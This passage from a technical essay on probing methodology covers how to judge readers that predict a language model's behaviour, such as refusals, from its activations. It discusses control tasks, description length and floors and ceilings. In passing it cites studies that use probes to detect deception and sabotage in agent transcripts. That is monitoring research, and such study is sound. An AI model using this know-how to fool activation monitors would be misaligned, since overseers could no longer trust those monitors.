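| Small network | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The language model has the lowest loss on the training data, the small network on new prompts, and the linear reader on new topics. The small network's loss on new prompts is 0.55 bits, the figure from the earlier refusal example. Subtracting the lowest loss in each held-out column from 0.971 gives 0.42 bits recovered on new prompts and 0.31 on new topics.

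The best reader changes because extra capacity lets a reader learn patterns that hold only in part of the data. A linear reader can learn little more than which features make refusal more or less likely. The small network can also learn combinations, such as that a weapons feature matters less when a fiction feature is strong. That helps with any new prompt about weapons, but on a prompt about fraud, the weapons feature may be inactive and the combination useless or misleading. The language model can also learn how the target model responded to individual templates, which doesn't help with either kind of prompt.

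The gap between training and held-out loss indicates what to try next. The linear reader's loss is only 0.02 bits higher on new prompts than in training, so more data of the same kind would help it little, and a more flexible reader might do better. The language model's loss is 0.38 bits higher because it has memorised a good deal, and more varied training prompts or earlier stopping might help. If every reader has a high loss even in training, either the readout lacks the information or the training failed. Planting a known signal in the readout can distinguish the two.

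Leakage would hide these results. Suppose 75 per cent of the supposedly new prompts had near copies in the training data, and each reader predicted those as well as it predicts its training data. The losses would be about 0.61 bits for the linear reader, 0.50 for the small network and 0.30 for the language model. The researcher would then choose the language model, even though it is the worst of the three on new topics.

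Simple readers don't always do best on unfamiliar data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes ranging from linear classifiers to a small transformer on 28 families of data about falsehoods, and found that both more capacity and more data improved the detection of sabotage in long agent transcripts. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared logistic regression with several more structured probes for detecting deception and found mixed evidence that more expressive probes do better. Capacity probably helps most when the training data are varied enough that memorising one family doesn't help with another.

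Without held-out data, memorisation is easy to mistake for success. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 small networks as probes and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the top ten. On the training data, 591 probes were at least 95 per cent accurate. On the test set, only 165 of these reached 50 per cent, and the other 426 scored below 10 per cent.

### Control tasks

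Even a clean held-out score may not show how a reader makes its predictions. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this, still in use, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A high score might mean that ELMo represents parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned to identify each word and assign its usual label.

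To measure this second ability, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a conjunction. Nothing in ELMo's training could have prepared it for these labels, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

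The labels in a control task must be random but consistent, so that a word has the same label each time it occurs. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but they leave out the need for consistency. If each occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of held-out words, and every probe would appear equally selective.

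| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on the real task but differ on the control task, because the large network can memorise arbitrary labels for most of the words it is given. Shrinking the hidden layer helped and barely reduced accuracy on the real task, whereas dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't help.

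Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 per cent against 96.6. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which would help a probe guess the part of speech even if that layer doesn't represent grammar any better.

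For a reader of refusals, the researcher could toss a coin for each template to label all its prompts "refuses" or "complies", then train the same reader on these labels. The test prompts must come from the same templates as the training prompts. If the reader does well, the readout identifies the template and the reader has enough capacity to store a label for each one. Part of its score on real refusals could then also come from memorising templates. This control is pointless with new templates, because no reader can predict their coin tosses. Splitting by template already prevents this kind of memorisation from raising the score, so control tasks are most useful when the training and test data have to share something, such as templates.

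*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to such a case. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. The paper's first control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they had learned something beyond position.

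The method is harder to interpret when the reader is a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe and found that it scored 74.48 per cent on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This small gap would usually mean that it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should be able to learn the random labels from any representations.

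This objection seems right, because control accuracy depends both on the reader's ability to memorise and on how easily the readout identifies the word or template. Selectivity is therefore more reliable for comparing readers on one readout than for comparing readouts. A low value is a reason to split the data more strictly, but it doesn't prove that the readout lacks the information.

### Description length

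Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* describes an online code that measures how well a probe predicts throughout training instead of only at the end. To apply it to a reader, suppose two people both have the readouts, but only one has the behaviour labels and wants to send them using as few bits as possible. She sends the first block uncompressed. Both then train identical readers on that block, and she uses the reader's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until all the labels are sent.

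With *K* possible labels, block boundaries at *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S and *p*ᵢ for the reader trained on the first *t*ᵢ cases, the total is

*L*_online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels from *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | readouts of the same cases)

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. Every prediction concerns labels that the reader hasn't yet seen, so memorising past labels shortens the code only if it helps with later ones.

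In this invented example, the same small network learns from two different readouts.

| Prompts already sent | Prompts in the next block | Loss per prompt, readout A (bits) | Loss per prompt, readout B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Total code length | 1,600 | 954 | 1,085 |

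A single test at the end would give both readouts a loss of 0.55 bits, but the code for B is 131 bits longer because the reader needed more examples to learn from B. An auditor with only 200 labelled cases would do much better with A.

The tests used the same ELMo data as Hewitt and Liang. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the large probe was more accurate on the random labels than on real parts of speech, 96.3 per cent against 93.7. The online code ranked the two tasks more sensibly, with 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on that layer favoured the random labels in eight, while description length favoured the real ones in all ten. Description length also ranked layers more consistently when only the random seed changed. Accuracy was higher on the first layer than on the second with one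 seed and lower with another, but the first layer always had the shorter code.

They also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself and prunes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On the lowest layer, the probe for real parts of speech kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random labels kept 214 and 137. The two codes gave largely the same results, and the online code is easier to use because it requires no change to the probe or its loss. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also uses description-length probes.

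If prompts from the same template appear in several blocks, a reader can shorten the code by recognising the template, so each template should stay within one block. The code length also excludes whatever a language-model reader learned in pretraining, because the sender and receiver agree on its starting weights beforehand. A short code may therefore mean that the readout is easy to use, or only that the reader had already learned a good deal about the behaviour in pretraining.

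### Whether a small reader can memorise

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning as State Transition* that a reader with few trainable parameters can't achieve high accuracy by itself on a sufficiently complex task. They use V-probing, which is unrelated to V-information despite its name. It freezes a language model and trains a few special tokens, a small adapter on the embeddings, and a linear classifier on the model's last activation vector.

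Their proof concerns *N* yes-or-no labels that are independent coin tosses, about which the frozen model knows nothing. Suppose the trained parameters hold at most *P* bits. The predictions can then share at most *P* bits with the labels, so at least *N* − *P* bits of uncertainty remain. Fano's inequality converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate, and Pinsker's inequality simplifies the result to

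expected training accuracy ≤ ½ + √((ln 2 / 2) × *P*/*N*)

The bound works well for a very small reader. A linear reader of 16 fixed features has 17 parameters, or 272 bits at 16 bits each. With 20,000 training prompts, it can fit at most 57 per cent of random labels. With 800 prompts, the limit rises to 84 per cent.

The bound is uninformative for larger readers, because it falls below 100 per cent only when *P* is less than about 0.72*N*. Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples for their logic puzzles, which puts that limit at about 14,400 bits. Qwen2.5-7B, their main target model, has activation vectors of 3,584 entries, so the linear classifier alone has 7,168 weights for a yes-or-no task, or 114,688 bits at 16 bits each. The formula then gives a maximum accuracy of 191 per cent. The classifier's effective capacity is surely lower than its storage, but the proof gives no way to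 measure it. A standard calculation suggests that a least-squares fit on 3,584 inputs would get about 68 per cent of 20,000 coin-toss labels right in training, so even one linear layer can memorise quite a lot. The adapter for a single weight matrix in Predictive Concept Decoders has 131,072 parameters. At 16 bits each, it would take about 2.9 million labels to bring the bound down to 100 per cent.

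The bound also applies only to training accuracy. On held-out coin tosses, every reader has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, whatever its capacity, so a researcher with a clean test set doesn't need the bound to detect memorisation. The bound doesn't apply to labels that follow a rule, either. The two-layer reader in the earlier exclusive-or example has only nine parameters, yet it can predict any number of labels correctly once it has learned the rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high training accuracy means the model's existing parameters contain information about the labels, but a simple rule that the probe learned from the inputs could also explain that accuracy.

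Their experimental check is more useful than the proof. They trained the same probe on a randomly initialised model, which contains no learned information about the task. On true-or-false versions of their tasks, its accuracy was between 51 and 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They say this baseline generally fails to outperform majority guessing, but their results include exceptions. On multiple-choice questions about chains of logical statements, where guessing gets 25 per cent, the probe on the random model scored 35 to 57 per cent. With the pretrained model, the probe scored 89 to 100 per cent on the same questions, so pretraining clearly contributed, but the probe had evidently learned part of the task on its own.

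### Mappings the target model does not use

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) warns that high-capacity probes can memorise quirks of a dataset and learn mappings that the language model doesn't implement. The high scores that result are not evidence of how the model works.

A held-out split addresses only part of this warning. New templates and topics expose a reader that has memorised quirks, but a mapping can generalise to every split even if the target model doesn't use it. Restricting the reader to a few parameters also doesn't prevent this, as the nine-parameter reader shows. The score still fairly measures recoverable information, because the readout does allow the prediction.

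The team's experiments don't test the warning directly. They trained two-layer networks on a model's activations over the start of a sequence to predict tokens at various later positions. These probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token, so there was no inflated score to explain. The team preferred to compress the activations into discrete codes without labels, then estimate the mutual information between the codes. This avoids training a probe to fit the target, but the compression discards information, so they use the results only for comparisons within one experiment.

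Another objection is that a probe's loss depends on how variable the target is. A probe achieves zero error on a constant target without learning anything about it. For refusals, subtracting the loss from the entropy on the same cases already corrects for this.

### How large the test set has to be

A reader that is 80 per cent accurate on 2,000 independent prompts has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) = 0.009

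or 0.9 percentage points. Prompts from the same template aren't independent, because a reader that gets one of them right will probably get the others right too. With *m* prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between the results within a template, the variance increases by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For 100 templates of 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The standard error is then 0.9 × √6.7, or about 2.3 points, the same as for a test with about 300 independent prompts.

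Writing more prompts from the same templates barely reduces the standard error. With 200 prompts per template, or 20,000 in all, it would still be 2.2 points. With 1,000 templates of two prompts each, it would be 1.0 points, using only 2,000 prompts. The problem is worse for topics, because few datasets have more than about a dozen. If a test set covers five new topics, the effective sample size is close to five, however many prompts each topic has.

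The researcher can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole templates at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. To compare two readers, it is better to take the difference between their losses on each prompt and resample those differences by template. Both readers tend to do badly on the same prompts, so the difference is usually less noisy than either score. In the invented table, the small network is only 0.03 bits better than the language model on new prompts and 0.02 bits worse than the linear reader on new topics. With a few thousand prompts from 100 templates, either ranking could easily be due to which templates ended up in the test set.

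## Setting the floor and the ceiling for a score

On new prompts, the small network in the refusal example recovers 0.42 of the 0.971 bits of uncertainty. How good that is depends on how well readers given other inputs do. If a reader of the prompt text did just as well, the readout might only describe the prompt. The readout would have kept everything that a reader of the full activations can use if such a reader did no better than the small network. Suppose the researcher trains readers on these other inputs and measures their losses on the same prompts.

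| What the reader receives | Held-out loss (bits) | Recovered (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 0 |
| Prompt text | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Compact readout | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Prompt text and compact readout | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Full activations | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The prompt text sets the floor for a score, and the full activations set the ceiling. Lower loss is better, so the floor is the higher of the two losses.

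### Chance and shuffled readouts

The easiest floor to beat is the base rate. A score in bits already subtracts it, but accuracy doesn't, so a reader that always predicts compliance is right 60 per cent of the time.

Shuffling the readouts tests whether the reader is getting information from anything else. The researcher gives each prompt the readout of another prompt chosen at random, then retrains the reader. Its loss should be about 0.97 bits or slightly higher. If the loss is clearly lower, there is another source of information, perhaps because part of the prompt has leaked into the reader's input. Shuffling only among prompts on the same topic sets a higher floor, because the reader can still recognise the topic and learn its refusal rate. The real readout can beat that floor only if it distinguishes between prompts on the same topic.

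*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) reports both a shuffled floor and a text floor. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer, Rana averaged the activations from questions that had received it, then used the nearest average to predict the model's answer to a new question. At the best layer, this was right for 86 to 94 per cent of questions, depending on the model. After shuffling the answers, it was right for only 6 to 8 per cent. A version that used only the spelling of the question's text was right for 11 to 18 per cent, because a Japanese-sounding name, for example, hints at the answer.

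Both floors are far below the peak, so the choice between them hardly matters there. It matters more in the earlier layers, where the method was right 20 to 55 per cent of the time. Rana suggests that this early signal may come from information the model holds about a name before it retrieves the fact. The spelling floor can't rule that out, because its only information about names comes from the training questions.

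### Which text reader to use

A text floor depends on which model reads the text. On the refusal prompts, a classifier that counts words might have a loss of 0.70 bits and a fine-tuned language model 0.60. A copy of the target model can recompute the activations from the prompt, so it could do as well as any reader of those activations. A text reader that starts as a copy of the target is therefore closer to a ceiling than a floor.

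In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) compared readers that all received the same text. Their main target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, writes out long reasoning before it answers. They ran it ten times on each prompt and trained a reader, called a Behavior Forecaster, to predict from the text of one run (the prompt, reasoning and answer) how often the other runs reach the same answer. A separate forecaster predicts how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer. Its labels come from ten more runs for each part removed.

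GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 received the same text and forecasting tasks as the forecaster, but had no training on the target's behaviour. The forecaster was more accurate than either model on both tasks, across mathematical word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. It also used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute.

None of the readers received any activations, so the forecaster had no extra input and its lead must come from its training, starting weights or design. It starts with the target's own weights, so before training it computes the same activations as the target would on the same text. Levy and colleagues report that it needed both these weights and fine-tuning of the whole model to do well. In one of their comparisons, a model that started from randomised weights did worse. But randomising the weights destroys everything a model has learned, so that comparison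 doesn't by itself show that the target's weights are better than those of another pretrained model.

Asking a capable language model to read the text isn't enough to set a floor. In this case the floor would have been too low, and a trained reader of some compact readout could have beaten it even if the readout contained nothing special. The text reader needs the same training labels as the readout reader.

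### An untrained target model

Another floor comes from a copy of the target model with random weights, like the one Zhang and colleagues used to check their probe. The researcher runs this copy on the same prompts and trains a reader to predict the real target's refusals from its activations, which can contain only a scrambled version of the prompt. If the readout uses a sparse autoencoder, the random model needs a new one, because one fitted to the trained model's activations won't suit it.

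This floor can be high. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. One task was indirect-object identification, with prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the right next word is "Jane". The probe had to tell from the model's final activations whether the recipient was the first or second name. At initialization, before any training, the probe's accuracy was 0.928.

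The prompts came in pairs with the same words in a different order, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the words. Random weights still mix earlier tokens into the last position, and this evidently preserved enough information about word order for a probe to detect. Training raised probe accuracy by only about 0.07, to 1.00, so the final score alone would overstate how much the model had learned about tracking who receives the ring.

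Other tasks had much lower floors. On prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural scored 0.60 at initialization and 0.93 after 512 training steps, when the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. That early gain is good evidence of learning. Probes for which of two numbers was larger already scored 0.86 at initialization. He and colleagues think these probes may have learned a value for each number from its token, since the same numbers appeared in training and test pairs. They conclude that the high scores on these tasks don't show that the model encodes the comparison.

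### What the reader already knows

A language-model reader can answer some questions without a readout. To measure this, the researcher replaces the readout with a blank and trains the reader on the questions alone. If every question is "Will the model refuse?", the reader can learn only the base rate. If the questions vary, as in "Will the model explain how to pick a lock?", the reader can use prior knowledge about language models to predict the answers fairly well.

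*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied similar checks to verbalizers, the paper's term for language models that describe or answer questions about activations. Privileged information here means anything available only from a model's internal state. The paper used a benchmark from earlier work, in which the target model reads a subject, such as a country, and the verbalizer has to name a related fact, such as its currency.

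LatentQA's trained readers were tested alongside Patchscopes, which inserts an activation vector into a language model's processing of another prompt and needs no training. For comparison, the same language model was given the original text and the question, but no activations.

| Average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
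| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

On average, neither method did better than answering from the text. The team then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had a language model answer from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this matched the LatentQA reader's accuracy. A reader could therefore succeed on this benchmark by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge, although the experiment doesn't show that the readers work this way.

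In further controlled experiments, the team separated the two models' knowledge. The descriptions often reflected facts stored in the verbalizer's weights rather than the target's. Li and colleagues conclude only that these benchmarks can't reveal privileged information in activations, not that activations contain none. A better test needs answers that are in neither the prompt nor the reader's weights, such as details from the invented biographies that Karvonen and colleagues trained their target models on.

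### How good a reader could be

The full activations are the usual ceiling for a compact readout, because the readout is computed from them. A trained reader can still do worse with the activations than with the readout, as Huang and colleagues sometimes found. If the activation reader in the refusal example had a loss of 0.60 bits, worse than the readout's 0.55, it could not serve as a ceiling. The researcher would need to train it better or try a simpler reader.

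A stricter ceiling is the best score any reader could get from the full input. No reader can do better than predicting the target model's own refusal probability, which the target computes from that input. If the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the ceiling is a loss of zero. If it samples its replies, the lowest possible expected loss on a prompt is the entropy of the target's choice between refusing and complying. The researcher can estimate this entropy by running the target many times on each prompt.

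Suppose this averages 0.30 bits across the test prompts. Then no reader can have an expected loss below 0.30 bits on sampled replies, and the activation reader's loss of 0.40 is only 0.10 bits above that limit. The layer and tokens it reads might lack the information needed to close the gap, or the reader might have failed to use that information.

Too few repeats make the ceiling look better than it is, because small samples tend to look more one-sided than the behaviour they come from. For a prompt with a 70 per cent refusal rate, ten replies give an average entropy estimate of 0.80 bits, when the true figure is 0.88. A reader then appears to have more room for improvement than it does.

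Neuroscientists use a similar limit called the noise ceiling. Garg describes it as the part of a neural response that repeats across identical trials, which no model can exceed.

### The share of the gap

With a floor and a ceiling, a reader's loss becomes a share of the distance between them:

share = (floor loss − reader loss) / (floor loss − ceiling loss)

The refusal readout closes (0.70 − 0.55) / (0.70 − 0.40), or 50 per cent, of the gap between a reader of the text and a reader of the full activations. This percentage changes a lot with the choice of reference points.

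| Floor | Ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (0.97) | Full activations (0.40) | 74% |
| Prompt text, word counts (0.70) | Full activations (0.40) | 50% |
| Prompt text, word counts (0.70) | Repeat samples (0.30) | 38% |
| Prompt text, fine-tuned language model (0.60) | Full activations (0.40) | 25% |

The reader and readout are the same in every row, so a share can't be interpreted without the losses behind it and a description of the readers that produced them. Underestimating how well a text reader could do, or training the activation reader badly, makes the readout look better.

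### What the readout adds to the text

The loss is 0.70 bits with the text alone, 0.55 with the readout alone, and 0.50 with both. An auditor who can use only one of them therefore gains 0.15 bits by choosing the readout over the text, while an auditor who already has the text gains 0.20 bits by adding the readout.

The difference is the 0.05 bits that the text adds when the reader already has the readout. The readout lacks this information, so subtracting the two separate scores deducts it from the readout's contribution, giving 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 bits.

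The larger figure is an estimate of conditional V-information, the version of V-information that Hewitt and colleagues defined to count only what a readout adds to a baseline. For a readout *Z*, a behaviour *Y* and a baseline *B*, such as the prompt text,

*I*_V(*Z*→*Y*|*B*) = *H*_V(*Y*|*B*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*B*, *Z*)

To estimate what a readout adds to a baseline, the researcher trains one reader on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and readout together. Hewitt and colleagues used a language model's first layer of word vectors as the baseline and measured what deeper layers add. A deep layer may have lost some information about the identity of the current word, which lowers its score when layers are scored separately. According to Garg, the conditional measure showed that deeper layers add more than separate comparisons had suggested.

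Separate scores can miss a contribution completely. In the earlier exclusive-or example, suppose the text reveals only one of the two features and the readout reveals only the other. A reader given either input alone recovers nothing, so the separate scores differ by zero, but a flexible reader given both recovers the full bit.

Even the 0.20 bits may already be in the text. By the data-processing inequality, an ideal reader of the prompt would gain nothing from the readout. The figure measures information that the target had already worked out and that this particular reader couldn't work out from the text. That information can still be very useful to an auditor, but the figure would probably be smaller with a stronger text reader.

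### Published scores against a floor

Garg's paper, published in October 2026, gives floors and ceilings a general definition and applies them to existing results. It scores probes by *R*², the share of a target's variance that they explain. Let *T* be the quantity the probe has to predict, *O* a restricted set of information that the researcher declares in advance, and *I* all the information the model receives. Then

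floor = 1 − E[Var(*T*|*O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T*|*I*)] / Var(*T*)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(*T*|*O*) is the variance in *T* that remains once the restricted information *O* is known, so the floor is the best *R*² achievable from *O* alone. The normalised score is the probe's *R*² minus the floor, divided by the headroom.

Headroom can disappear in two ways. Suppose *T* depends on *O* and on a hidden quantity *Z*, which the model has to infer from further evidence *X*. If changing *Z* barely changes *T*, knowing *Z* hardly helps, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. If *X* reveals little about *Z*, the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg proves a bound for each case:

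headroom ≤ E[*L*(*O*)² Var(*Z*|*O*)] / Var(*T*)

headroom ≤ *M*² *I*(*X*;*Z*|*O*) / (2 Var(*T*))

*L*(*O*) limits how fast *T* can change with *Z*, *M* is the most *T* can change as *Z* varies, and *I*(*X*;*Z*|*O*) is the mutual information in nats. For refusals, the floor would approach the ceiling if the target refused all prompts containing the word "bomb" and only those prompts. The ceiling would fall towards the floor if the target's refusals were mostly random.

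The main experiment shows why a falling score can be misleading. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of 32 simulated studies into one estimate. The models received each study's result and sampling variance but had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. The probe's target was the total precision of the studies, which depends on both kinds of variation. Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly because the data were simulated.

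When the data changed so that sampling noise dominated, the largest model's error rose twelvefold and the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. *R*² fell because the new data contained less information about the target, not because the model's internal representation had broken down. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78 per cent of the headroom between them before the change and 82 per cent after it.

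Conditional probing would not have revealed this. With linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the activations to the restricted information fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which again suggests a worse representation. But the headroom also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain stayed at 95 per cent of the headroom. A conditional score therefore also needs a ceiling to be comparable across datasets.

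Floors also changed the comparison between datasets for scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. On one dataset its probe scored 0.81, but sequencing depth (how thoroughly each cell was sampled) gave a floor of 0.60. On another the probe scored only 0.57, with a floor of 0.13. The probe covered similar shares of the distance from floor to ceiling on both datasets, 57 and 52 per cent. In a chemistry model, a score of only 0.56 was 69 per cent of the way from a floor of 0.39 to a ceiling of 0.63. For recordings from an animal's brain, the floors were near 0.1 and the ceilings near 1, so normalising made little difference.

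Garg then revisited four well-known claims about what language models represent. Most of the floors came from classifiers that counted short sequences of letters or words in the input. For Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, the floor came from a record of who had placed each disc, ignoring flips. The table shows some of the results, with *R*² for locations and accuracy for the rest.

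| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
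| User's gender, from a conversation | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

The claim about world geography is well supported, but the one about New York isn't, because the place names there often contain boroughs and numbers. The Othello result depends on the encoding. A linear probe for black and white does worse than the record of disc placement, while a probe for "mine" and "theirs" captures nearly all the effect of the flips.

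For truth, how much a probe's score shows depends on the test set. When the training and test statements both compared numbers, a classifier that used only the wording was 97 to 99 per cent accurate, so a high probe score there shows little. On translations, the same kind of classifier was at chance, and the probes still reached 97 per cent.

The results on user attributes matter most for reader models, since several of the readers described earlier also predict what a model assumes about its user. Probes had identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chat model with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, and Garg's word-counting classifier reached 92 to 98 per cent. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't establish whether the target model represents its user. The 27 per cent in the table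 is also unreliable. The gap between floor and ceiling is only 0.08, so a two-point difference in accuracy is a quarter of it, and the floor's margin of error is more than two points.

These shares are also approximate because Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling for most of the language-model probes and set it to 1, which makes any positive share too low. A stronger text reader would lower the shares further. For example, a pretrained language model would presumably be much better at placing a city from its name than a reader that uses letter counts, which contain no facts about geography.

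Garg recommends declaring the floor before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several increasingly strict floors when there is no obvious choice. In Othello, a nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 72 per cent of the headroom above a floor based only on the move number and the square's position. When the floor also included who had placed each disc, the same probe recovered 45 per cent.

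## What a high reader score shows

Given the compact readout, a small network predicts the target model's refusals with a loss of 0.55 bits on new prompts about familiar topics, compared with 0.70 bits for a reader that counts the words in the prompt. The score shows little beyond that, because it applies only to one distribution of prompts, one reader class, one behaviour and one readout, and it depends on the baseline the researcher chose.

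The score alone doesn't show that the target model uses these features to decide whether to refuse, or that anyone who reads the features' labels will understand the decision.

### Prediction through a common cause

Suppose 40 of 100 prompts ask for something harmful, and the target model refuses exactly those 40. A feature for legal liability is active on 36 of the harmful prompts and 6 of the harmless ones, because harmful requests often involve crimes. A reader that predicts refusal whenever this feature is active is right 90 per cent of the time, and knowing whether the feature is active removes 0.51 of the 0.971 bits of uncertainty about refusal.

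The target model's refusals might nevertheless depend on a separate danger feature, not the legal one. Harmful requests would then both activate the legal feature and cause refusals, so the feature would predict refusals even though removing it would not change any of them. Testing on held-out prompts can't reveal this, because the legal feature and refusals are correlated there too.

A high score also doesn't show where in the model a decision happens. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes on the activations of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, to distinguish between tasks. The probes were 100 per cent accurate at all 32 layers, but interventions had an effect only in one early region. The paper attributes the perfect scores to words such as "True" and "or" in the tasks, which a probe can detect at any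 layer.

### Right answers inside wrong ones

A model's activations can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call one form of this a procedural hallucination, where a model fails to report a value stated in its prompt. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", sets KEY2 to "banana" after a long stretch of filler, and asks for KEY1 after more filler. With about 50 possible answers, guessing is right about 2 per cent of the time.

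The team trained a linear probe on the trials in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, chose a wrong candidate, to see if the probe could predict the right one. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 0.739 on the final layer but only 0.083 on a middle layer. With 512 tokens of filler, the model never answered correctly, and the probe's accuracy on the final layer fell to 0.390.

Karim and colleagues describe the gap with two quantities. If *V* is the right answer, *H* the final activations and *Y* the candidate the model prefers, the available information is *I*(*V*;*H*), the used information is *I*(*V*;*Y*), and

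routing efficiency = *I*(*V*;*Y*) / *I*(*V*;*H*)

They convert accuracies into information and get about 2.32 nats for the probe and at least 0.45 for the model's own answers. This doesn't prove that the model used less than the probe found, because 0.45 is only a lower bound. They treat the 2.32 as a rough guide, since it covers only the trials with errors. The plain accuracies are more convincing, as is a further experiment that copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. Late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, and late feed-forward layers tended to corrupt it. All these results come from artificial tasks, and the team leaves open whether the same mechanism explains errors on real documents.

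However, this probe's output would have incorrectly predicted Qwen's response on every trial where that output was the right answer.

Training can also change a model's output while leaving the stored information nearly unchanged. *From Representation to Readout* measured both in Tulu2-7B before and after further training. Two reinforcement-learning methods, designed to reveal which examples a model had trained on, reduced the information expressed through the model's own output step by up to 0.83 nats per token. The information a linear probe could recover changed by at most about 0.10 nats.

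### Directions that predict but do not steer

If a reader's direction controls the behaviour, adding that direction to the activations (steering) should change the output. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight checkpoints of each and four families of short-answer tasks. A linear probe identified the correct label almost perfectly from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 for every model.

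Xun then added the probe's direction *ŵ*, scaled to length 1, to the activations *a*:

*a* ← *a* + λ*ŵ*

where λ sets the strength. The outcome was the change in the answer token's lead over its closest rival, compared with the effect of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no more than a random one. Four of the other five came in the first 2,000 steps, and there the edit pushed the model away from the answer. The only significant push towards the answer was in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and it had vanished by step 16,000.

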